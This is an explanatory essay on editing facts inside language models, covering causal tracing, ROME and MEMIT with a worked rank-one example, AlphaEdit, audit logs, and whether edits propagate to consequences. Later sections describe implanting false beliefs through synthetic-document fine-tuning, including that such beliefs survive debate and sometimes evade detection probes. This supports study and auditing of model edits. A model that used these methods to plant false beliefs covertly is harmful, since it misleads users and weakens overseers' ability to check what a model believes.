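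In this network, neuron 1 responds positively only to Leeds, so an experimenter might well name it the Leeds neuron. But switching it off also weakens the signals for Oslo and Turin from 1 to 0.75, so an edit to that neuron would unintentionally affect those two cities. The information about each city is compact, but it lies along a direction rather than in a single neuron.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this when features are rarely active together. It is less clear how much superposition obscures the units of a real language model. One way to look past it is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations using a few features from a much longer list. Judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the original feed-forward units aren't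 much harder to interpret than these features. But even if a person can interpret a unit, other units may carry the same information.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the steps of the computation that a correct answer depends on. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

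1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one hidden state, at a chosen layer and token, with the copy from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

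The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

Repeating the third run for every layer and token produces a map of the states that matter.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. As expected, restoring states near the end of the computation brought the answer back. But restoring one state much earlier, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, also had a strong effect, recovering 8.7 percentage points. At that token, restoring the contributions of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for those of attention.

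They therefore proposed that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what it has learned about the subject. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

The location is less precise than it appears on the map. Restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time to get the figures for feed-forward layers and attention. Niu and colleagues also found no visible division of labour between early feed-forward layers and late attention for grammar or for many individual facts.

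### Reading, acting and editing

Someone who says that a fact is in layer 15 may be making any of three claims:

- **The fact can be read there.** A researcher can predict "Leeds" from the hidden states at layer 15, for instance with a simple classifier. The model itself may not use this information.
- **The fact acts there.** Changing the hidden states at layer 15 changes whether the model answers "Leeds". Causal tracing provides evidence of this kind.
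- **The fact can be edited there.** Changing the weights of layer 15 can make the model answer "Oslo".

It seems natural that one should edit a fact in the layer where it acts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact and then tried to replace it with a false one at nine different layers, using ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues had built on their tracing results. The rewrite score measured how far the edit raised the probability p of the false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

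rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores, although the two should rise together if facts are easiest to edit where they act. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

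ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation in its scores probably came from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rewordings and related subjects, and when they used other editing methods and GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks in which the location of a fact should matter more, such as erasing or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

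They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so a strong enough addition in one layer can override what several others contributed. They admit that this is puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and they leave the question open. Their experiments covered only short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

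Meng and colleagues had reported that tracing and editing agreed, because on average both gave their best results in the middle layers. Both findings can be true, because the averages point to a sensible default layer even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose a better layer for that fact. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a software library.

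This matters for an audit because an edit can succeed without changing the weights that produced the old answer. The model may then contain both the old association and a new one that overrides it.

### How ROME writes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one weight matrix W in one feed-forward layer, the matrix that contains the values in Geva and colleagues' description. ROME uses the terms "key" and "value" differently. Its key k is the full list of the units' activations when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and its value is the layer's output, Wk. Because a key is a direction across all the units, superposition is less of an obstacle for ROME than for methods that edit single neurons.

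To move the firm's headquarters to Oslo, an editor takes three steps.

1. **Choose the key.** The editor runs the model on about fifty short random texts, each followed by the firm's name, and averages the activations. This makes the edit less dependent on the words that come before the name.
2. **Choose the value.** With all weights fixed, gradient descent searches for an output v that makes the model complete "The firm's headquarters is in" with "Oslo". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The firm is a", so that the firm remains a firm.
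3. **Insert the pair.** The editor changes W so that the key k now produces v, while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses, and let the columns of V be their values. Assume that W is the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

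W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error under the condition W′k = v. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, gives

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Write C for K Kᵀ, which records how strongly the activations of each pair of units vary together. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V:

(W′ − W) C = Λkᵀ

Since C is symmetric, it follows that

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

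Putting this into the condition W′k = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current output. The change to W has rank one because it is a single column, Λ, multiplied by a single row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that W is a perfect fit. Minimising the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the keys in K gives the same formula.

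### A worked edit

Take a layer with two units whose matrix W is the identity, so that every output equals its input. Suppose the layer already uses the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). The calculation runs as follows:

C⁻¹k = (2/3, −1/3)

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 2/3

v − Wk = (−1, 1)

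Λ = (−1.5, 1.5)

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0.5], [1, −0.5]] = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

The edit reaches its target exactly and leaves the output for (1, 2) unchanged, but it alters the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 1). For any input x, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx. This number is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 for (1, 2) and −1/3 for (0, 1). Whether the edit changes the output for an input depends only on this number, not on what the input is about.

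The matrix C determines how the edit spreads error across other inputs. If the editor used the identity matrix instead, the output for (0, 1) would not change, but (1, 1) would produce (0, 2), giving a total squared error of 2 on these two inputs. With the correct C, the total is 1, the lowest possible value, but both outputs are wrong. So an edit can be the best available by ROME's criterion and still change outputs that the editor wanted to keep.

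### Results for single edits

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (he was a physicist). A model could not have learned these statements in training, so any success must come from the edit. They inserted 7,500 of the statements into GPT-2 XL, each separately, and obtained the following percentages.

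| Method | Target success | Generalisation to rewordings | Behavioural locality on similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

This was a clear advance in 2022, because the other methods that reliably inserted the new statement either generalised badly or damaged the model's answers about similar subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same three measures.

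The fine-tuning results show that changing a small part of a model's parameters can still affect its behaviour widely. Fine-tuning changed only one layer, but the model's score on similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 40.4%, and GPT-J's fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. ROME also edited one layer but did far less damage, so the effects depend on how a layer is changed as well as where the change is made.

The scores are also more lenient than they look, because an edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would have given some other answer. When 15 volunteers compared longer passages from ROME and the limited fine-tuning, they more often judged ROME's text to be consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

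### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Later in 2022, Meng and others published MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of V₁ the new values. As Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, write it, the update for one layer is

W′ = W + (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against changes to the old outputs, so a new key may not produce its value exactly. In the worked example, it makes only 40% of the requested change, and the target input produces (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0, 1). If the weight on C is cut to a hundredth, the edit makes 98.5% of the requested change, but the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 1) then change almost as much as they do under ROME. The record of a MEMIT edit should therefore include the weight given to C.

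MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. It first calculates the hidden state each subject should have after the last of these layers, then updates each layer in turn to supply part of the change needed to reach that state. Hase and colleagues note that, for a single fact, spreading the edit is the only difference from ROME.

Editing several facts about the same subject is difficult because the key depends on the firm's name and hardly at all on the question. A new headquarters and a new chief executive therefore have practically the same key but different values, and no matrix can turn one key into two outputs. A variant called MEMIT-Merge instead searches for a single value that makes the model give both new answers.

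Liu and colleagues found that models edited in this way repeated the new facts when prompted with the sentences used for the edit, but failed when a user asked for the same facts in an instruction. They examined 200 cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. When a fact was edited on its own, they could add random noise averaging 92.9 in size to the new value before the answer became unreliable. When facts were edited jointly, the limit was 23.3, and rewording the prompt shifted the layer's output by more than that, about 26.1.

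They attribute part of this shift to C, because multiplying by C⁻¹ can magnify small differences between the keys for two wordings. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift to about 17.4. They argue that this is safe because the keys of different subjects are almost perpendicular, which already limits the edit's effect on other subjects. The worked example shows why this might be true, since using the identity matrix leaves the output for (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the target, unchanged, but not the output for (1, 1). Small overlaps could still add up over many edits. The comparison between 26.1 and 23.3 is only suggestive, because a rewording doesn't shift the output in a random direction as noise does.

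### AlphaEdit

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the total disturbance small, but they don't guarantee that any particular input stays the same. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to provide such a guarantee. The editor first collects the keys to protect as the columns of a matrix K₀. A projection matrix P then removes from the update everything that could act on those keys. If Δ is the update before projection, the new matrix is

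W′ = W + ΔP, where PK₀ = 0

Whatever Δ is, it follows that W′K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's outputs for the protected keys can't change.

In the worked example, suppose the editor protects (1, 2). The update may then act only along the perpendicular direction, (2, −1). The target (1, 0) has a component in that direction, so there is room for the edit, and the projected update that reaches the target gives the same W′ as before:

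W′ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

Now suppose she also protects (0, 1), which the edit had damaged. The two protected inputs point in different directions and a plane has only two dimensions, so no direction remains for the update. P becomes zero and W can't change. Since (1, 0) = (1, 2) − 2 × (0, 1), any matrix that gives the old outputs for (1, 2) and (0, 1) must also give the old output for (1, 0), which is the output she wants to change.

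A real layer has thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room for edits, but the same limit applies. Keys collected from a large body of text use almost every direction at least slightly, so strict protection would forbid every edit. In practice, AlphaEdit allows edits along directions that the protected keys hardly use, which makes its guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the keys that the editor collected. The list of protected inputs is still useful to an auditor, because it specifies in advance what the edit should leave unchanged.

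### What an auditor gets

Liu and colleagues describe knowledge editing as a way to make "deliberate and auditable revisions" to what a model has stored in its weights. A ROME edit fits this description at the level of the weights. In GPT-2 XL, an edit may change all 10.24 million entries of a 1,600-by-6,400 matrix, but the two lists that make up the update, with 8,000 numbers in total, describe every change exactly. An auditor can confirm that the rest of the model is identical and subtract the update to restore the old weights, apart from rounding errors. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that the rank-one form may even help to identify the edited layer when nobody has kept a log.

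An auditor can also check that the update came from the stated procedure if the log includes the original weights, the layer, the random texts used for the key, the prompt and its new answer, the value v, and the matrix C. Anyone with these records can repeat the calculation in the last step and compare the result with the update.

But the calculation doesn't establish that the model's belief changed in the way a label such as "headquarters: Leeds → Oslo" describes. Gradient descent optimised v to make the model output "Oslo" after certain prompts, and v may have other effects. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL also generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A log entry that read "area of work: physics → medicine" wouldn't have included this unrequested claim.

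An edit can also change less than its label implies. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". By the definition of belief used here, which requires consistency across wordings, the edit changed the model's response to one word without changing its belief. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits.

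ROME can also edit things other than facts. Niu and colleagues used it to replace "are" with "is" after "the authors", and the model then made this grammatical mistake with "the authors" but not with "the pilots". This update has the same mathematical form as one that changes the location a model gives for a headquarters, so the auditor would have to question the edited model to find out which kind of change it was.

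## When one fact is changed, do its consequences change too?

An auditor who questions an edited model has to know which other answers should have changed. That was easy for the firm that moved from Leeds to Oslo, because a few stated rules fixed its country and currency. Most facts have no such rules. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) described twelve open problems with editing language models, several of which concern how to decide what else an edit should change. They then built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right consequences, and found that when an edit should have changed a model's other answers, it almost never did.

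### Why the right consequences are hard to specify

The consequences of a new fact depend on what else one believes. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world except one, and all the ravens among them were black. If the last object turns out to be a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If a billion objects remain unseen, seeing the apple gives her almost no evidence about ravens. Both conclusions are rational, so a tester can't mark a model's conclusion as wrong without knowing its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had taken background beliefs into account.

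A new fact can also leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both citizens of some other country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Many ordinary corrections raise the same problem because they retract a fact without replacing it. If a model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it can't infer from that where he lives instead.

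An edit usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence. Somebody may have moved the tower, built a copy of it or made a mistake, and each would have different consequences. Provenance therefore helps to determine what else should change, as well as who is responsible for the edit.

It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree, and some researchers think a model simulates different speakers in different contexts and has no beliefs of its own. Later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may produce a single set of beliefs, but nobody knows how fully it does. When an edit works in one context and fails in another, the editing method may be at fault, the model may never have been consistent, or the new context may have prompted it to imitate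 a different speaker.

### The holist objection

In 1970, the philosophers W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian described beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the centre, such as the laws of physics, are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but people may eventually give up any of them. This picture suggests an objection to local edits, which is that changing one belief may require changing others connected to it.

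Part of the objection concerns evidence. A doctor believes a patient has an infection because of a blood test, and she trusts the test because she believes the laboratory's equipment works. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the doctor has to doubt something else too, perhaps the equipment, and then she should be less confident in other patients' results. The objection also applies to meaning. Someone who insists that the United Kingdom is in Oceania but accepts everything else on the map may not mean by "Oceania" what other people mean. If beliefs depend on each other for evidence and meaning, nobody can revise exactly one belief, and a log entry that lists only one is incomplete.

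One reply is that locality is a matter of degree. Let P(b) be the probability that a rational reasoner gives to a belief b, and P(b | a) its probability after she learns a. The influence of a on b is

| P(b | a) − P(b) |

Holism suggests that an edit's influence on another belief b is rarely exactly zero, but it doesn't follow that the influence is often large. An auditor can set a threshold ε and count b as a consequence of the edit only if the influence exceeds ε. News that a stranger has changed jobs would then have a few consequences, while the discovery that gravity follows a different law would have a great many. If an edit changes what "Oceania" means in a model, the change should appear in the model's answers to other questions about Oceania, where a tester can count it.

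This reply works well for doses and headquarters, but much less well for beliefs near the centre of the web. Someone also has to choose the threshold ε, and the influence depends on the reasoner's background beliefs. Changes too small to count individually may add up over thousands of edits. An audit can still use the idea of a local edit, as long as the log records the threshold and the method for estimating influence.

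### An experiment with calculable consequences

To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on text they had generated. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used ten relations in five dependent pairs. For instance, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their citizenship. The text contained 100,000 facts and about 204 million tokens. They deliberately made it noisy by including ten sentences for each fact, at least six of which gave the correct answer. Other sentences labelled claims as true or false or joined them with "and", "or" and "not".

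The standard was a Bayesian reasoner, a program that calculates probabilities by counting sentences. A simplified example with two schools shows how it works. Suppose eight sentences say that Arthur Green went to architecture school and two say that he went to law school. The reasoner starts with a count of one for each school, so the probability of architecture school is 9/12, or 0.75. Suppose also that 80% of people from the architecture school are architects, compared with 10% of those from the law school. The probability that Green is an architect is then

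0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625

The edit says that he went to law school. The reasoner treats it as extra sentences, using just enough of them to raise the probability of law school to at least 0.95, which takes 168 in this example. The probability that he is an architect falls to

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

A rational reasoner should therefore change her mind about his job, even though the edit mentioned only his school.

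The language model had 83 million weights. After training on a billion tokens (about five passes through the text), it reproduced more than 90% of the facts correctly. Hase and colleagues then edited it using LoRA restricted to rank-one updates of matrices in the feed-forward layers, a method very similar to ROME. Each edit took 40 gradient steps. They ran 5,000 test cases, about half of which contradicted what the model had learned, and measured how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's most probable answer.

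| Question about | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the dependent answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 1.00 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.01 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Another relation for another subject | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.98 → 0.98 |

The edits always changed the facts they targeted and hardly affected other subjects. But when a dependent fact should have changed too, accuracy on it fell from 0.97 to 0.01, probably because the model kept giving the old answer and not because it had forgotten anything. Across all edits, accuracy on dependent facts fell by 17 percentage points, as expected if about 18% of the edits required a new dependent answer and the model almost always kept the old one.

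The model's probabilities also moved further from the reasoner's. On dependent facts that should have changed, the average error rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, the edited model stated that Grace Stone Coates had attended San Salvador University, but still didn't label the sentence "Grace Stone Coates educated at San Salvador University" as true.

The results were much better when an edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn. Accuracy on the target rose from 0 to 1.00, and accuracy on the dependent fact fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. The dependent answer was already right in these cases, so the edit made the one wrong answer consistent with the others. A log should therefore distinguish the correction of an isolated error from an update to a fact that has changed, because only the update can leave the model with outdated answers about the fact's consequences.

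### What the experiment shows about larger models

The experiment shows that an edit can pass tests of target success and behavioural locality while failing almost completely on propagation. So an auditor can't assume the consequences have changed just because scores on the target and on other subjects are good. This holds for models of any size, but the figure of 0.01 applies only to the model tested here.

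A model of this size may have been unable to make the inference even before editing. Its outputs already broke the rules for "not", "and" and "or", so its failures of logic are weak evidence about editing. It could also have memorised each person's occupation without learning that occupation depends on education. A useful control would be to give the unedited model only a new person's place of study and see whether it predicted a suitable job. Hase and colleagues don't report such a test, though they accept that a larger model might do better.

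Their standard is also stricter than common sense. In their artificial world, education alone determines the probabilities of a person's occupations, so sentences stating that Arthur Green is an architect are evidence only about people from his school, not about him in particular. The Bayesian reasoner follows this rule and changes his most likely occupation when given a different school for him. With a real biography, a direct statement of someone's job would normally outweigh news about their education, so it would often be sensible for the model to keep its answer.

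### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Researchers had already seen similar failures in pretrained models when they tested consequences that follow with certainty from an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of edits with questions about related facts. After an edit that makes Keir Starmer prime minister, for instance, a tester can ask which year the prime minister was born. Other questions refer to the subject by another name, or check that unrelated facts have stayed the same. The leading editing methods often failed to make the related changes, which the paper calls "ripple effects". *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, uses the same term for unwanted changes to neighbouring topics.

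*MQuAKE* (2023) focused on multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. With real changes such as new heads of state, every method except fine-tuning inserted the facts almost perfectly into GPT-J, but accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy recovered substantially when the edited models wrote out their reasoning step by step. This suggests that the edited fact was available but the models had trouble using it without first stating it. Accuracy fell further as more facts were edited at once.

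Scores on these benchmarks are less exact than they look. RippleEdits tests only a small share of an edit's possible consequences, and its original procedure leaves out questions when the edit failed, so different editing methods are scored on different questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this left between 18 and 99 edits to average over, and only eight or nine for some direct comparisons. A multi-hop answer may also be wrong because the model lacked one of the unedited facts it depends on. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) deals with this by testing each step separately as well as the whole chain.

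Most of these tests also replace a true fact with a false one. Hase and colleagues cite evidence from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes. But false edits may make propagation look harder than it would be for real news. For example, one edit in MQuAKE moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, which makes it unclear whether its teams could play in the European football championship.

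### Training an editor to carry consequences

Ordinary edits often change a fact without changing its consequences, but an editing method can be trained to change both. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs changes to the weights of the model being edited.

1. They take a sentence stating a new fact and compute the gradient that ordinary training on this sentence would use.
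2. The hypernetwork transforms the gradient, and they apply the result to the language model.
3. They ask the edited model questions whose answers follow from the fact. They then adjust the hypernetwork to make the right answers more probable.

If the questions are q₁ to q_P and the right answers a₁ to a_P, the training loss for step 3 is

L = −(1/P) Σ log p′(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where p′ is the probability given by the edited model. An older method called MEND also uses a hypernetwork, but trains it on rewordings of the edited fact. Once the hypernetwork is ready, an editor needs only the sentence and the first two steps.

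Liu, Durrett and Choi tested PropMEND on RippleEdits using a Llama model with about a billion weights. They noticed that the edited sentence contained the answer to 31.9% of the propagation questions, so a model could get these right by copying the answer. The table gives the percentages for the remaining questions.

| Method | Weights changed | Answers that should follow from the edit | Answers the edit shouldn't affect |
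|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | None | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Ordinary training on the fact | All | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary training on the fact | Three layers | 9.7 | 26.3 |
| MEMIT | Several layers | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| PropMEND | Three layers | 19.3 | 32.0 |
| PropMEND | A larger set of layers | 22.4 | 35.4 |

PropMEND more than doubled the model's accuracy on the consequences, though the model still got most of them wrong. An auditor should be suspicious that the model also improved on questions whose answers don't depend on the changed fact. If the edit had been behaviourally local, the model's wrong answers to these questions would have stayed wrong. The hypernetwork may have made the model better at this type of question in general.

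Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people, about whom a small model has little information, so the researchers invented people and linked them to well-known places and things. One fictional man was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The edited model then had to name, for instance, the currency of the country where he was born. A Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights answered 64.0% of these questions correctly when edited with PropMEND, slightly more than the 63.1% it answered correctly when the story was in the prompt. Accuracy on simple questions about the same places and things rose from 91.2% to 93.6%.

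These figures apply to places, things and relations that appeared in the hypernetwork's training data. When none of these had appeared there, accuracy fell to 17.7%, compared with 9.1% without an edit and 51.9% with the story in the prompt. A hypernetwork about twenty times as large, trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000, reached 98.5% on familiar material but only 17.8% when everything was new. PropMEND had learned to carry over the kinds of consequences it was trained on, but had little general ability to work out what follows from a fact.

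The practice questions also explain most of PropMEND's success. When the researchers replaced them with rewordings of the fact, the score of a version that edited five layers fell from 56.7% to 10.6% on familiar material. PropMEND has only been tested on single edits with short answers, and its hypernetwork is as large as the model being edited.

### Training on synthetic documents

Another approach is to write documents that treat the new fact as true and fine-tune the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believed facts inserted this way. The researchers started each edit with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the new claim was true, including supporting evidence and possible consequences. A language model then wrote news articles, academic papers, textbooks and other documents set in that world.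 The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The universe context deals with some of the difficulties described by Hase and colleagues. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, it isn't obvious whether the length of the Earth's year would change. The editor can decide this and explain it in the context, choosing one of the possible worlds instead of leaving the choice to the model.

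Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with two other ways of inserting 24 false claims of varying plausibility. One was a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), chosen as the most convincing of twenty. The other was AlphaEdit, which received the universe context as a series of single-sentence claims. For the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the edited models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

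Models used the false claims in these tasks after either prompting or training on synthetic documents. AlphaEdit often inserted one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. The prompted models tended to abandon the claim when challenged, but the models trained on documents usually defended it, even in a four-turn debate with another model or after an instruction to reason from first principles. In a separate test on a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

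The training worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so by the definition of belief used here, it had no settled belief about gravity. This fits Quine and Ullian's picture, since a law of physics is much closer to the centre of the web than the usual temperature for baking cakes.

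Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the inserted claims as true. Probes trained to detect inserted falsehoods identified most of them, but among the most plausible claims, they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents.

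The experiment is strong evidence that training on varied documents can produce deeper changes than AlphaEdit. It is weaker evidence about the effect of locality, because the methods differed in much more than the number of weights they changed. Training on documents gave the model thousands of examples of a world where the claim was true, while AlphaEdit used only short statements.

### Testing knowledge of future events

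The false claims in these experiments mostly conflict with something the model already knows. Real updates often concern new events, which contradict less of its existing knowledge. To cover this case, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, created ParallelEvents, the collection of fictional events on which they tested Synapse. It contains 41 connected sets of facts about elections, disasters, sporting events and crises. They checked the facts for consistency, for instance that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed, and edited about 35% of the entries by hand.

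Some questions require direct recall, while others require chaining together about three facts on average. Causal questions are about effects not stated in the inserted facts, such as how a World Cup victory would affect spending. A model gets credit if it identifies a relevant cause and the right direction of change.

In the main test, Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts into a model using 210 synthetic articles and about 28,000 questions. Each question had a preferred answer and a worse one that was outdated, invented or needlessly evasive, and they trained the model to favour the preferred answer. Another 28,000 general examples helped to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

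On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Synapse scored about ten percentage points higher than the best method that put facts in the prompt, mostly because it did better on questions that required reasoning. The prompt-based methods got about 91% of the direct questions right but only about 33% of the causal ones, often because the models declined to answer. Synapse did worse than prompting on direct questions because it struggled with exact figures, but supplying ten retrieved facts with the question corrected this.

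When Zheng and colleagues trained only on the generated questions and preferred answers, either with LoRA or in a single layer, accuracy was only about 12%. Synapse's training also used the worse answers, so this result doesn't show that a good update must change more weights.

Training on the events alone damaged other abilities. The Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 44.46% to 40.35%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 22.79% to 13.95%. When the training also included the general examples, the scores were 43.76% and 24.83%.

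Zheng and colleagues also inserted 100 false facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE. This test shows more clearly how far an update spreads, because some of the questions are about the same or similar subjects but should keep their old answers.

| Training data | Questions about the edits | New questions whose answers should change | Answers that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22% | 2% | 54.13% |
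| Edits only | 73.09% | 76% | 10.04% |
| Examples of unchanged facts only | 0.92% | 3% | 58.72% |
| Both | 85.02% | 77% | 52.07% |

Training only on the edits changed most of the answers that depended on them, but it also changed most of the answers that should have stayed the same. Adding examples of unchanged facts almost completely prevented the unwanted changes without reducing the intended ones. The model therefore learned from examples which answers should change and which should not, much as PropMEND learned consequences from practice questions.

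### Does an edit have to spread to carry its consequences?

These results suggest a trade-off. AlphaEdit makes small, calculated changes but updates few of a fact's consequences, while Synapse and synthetic documents update many more but use a lot of training. Their effects can also spread too far. Slocum and colleagues found that the model brought up the inserted claim in response to unrelated questions when it was trained without web pages in the data and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document.

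But changing more weights doesn't by itself make more of a fact's consequences change. In the tests on RippleEdits, ordinary training of all the weights did worse on questions about consequences than ordinary training of only three layers, and it damaged more of the other answers. PropMEND did about twice as well as ordinary training when both changed only three layers. A prompt changed no weights and did as well as the best version of PropMEND. Slocum and colleagues' own method used LoRA, so a developer could record the added weights and remove them, even though they affected many parts of the model's behaviour.

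The difference may depend on whether a model calculates a consequence or has memorised it. A model that works out a firm's currency from its country will give the new currency once the country is changed, but a model that has memorised the currency will keep giving the old one until that memory is changed too. Prompts and written reasoning help because they encourage the model to combine facts when it answers. The model trained by Hase and colleagues probably relied on memorised occupations, which would explain why it kept them after the edits to education.

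Propagation requires some answers besides the target to change, but unrelated answers can in principle stay the same. PropMEND propagated changes while leaving unrelated answers alone, though only on familiar material. The link between wide training and propagation is therefore a pattern in the methods tested so far, not an established rule. It is still a strong pattern, because no weight-editing method in these studies both worked from a brief statement of the fact and reliably handled new kinds of consequences.

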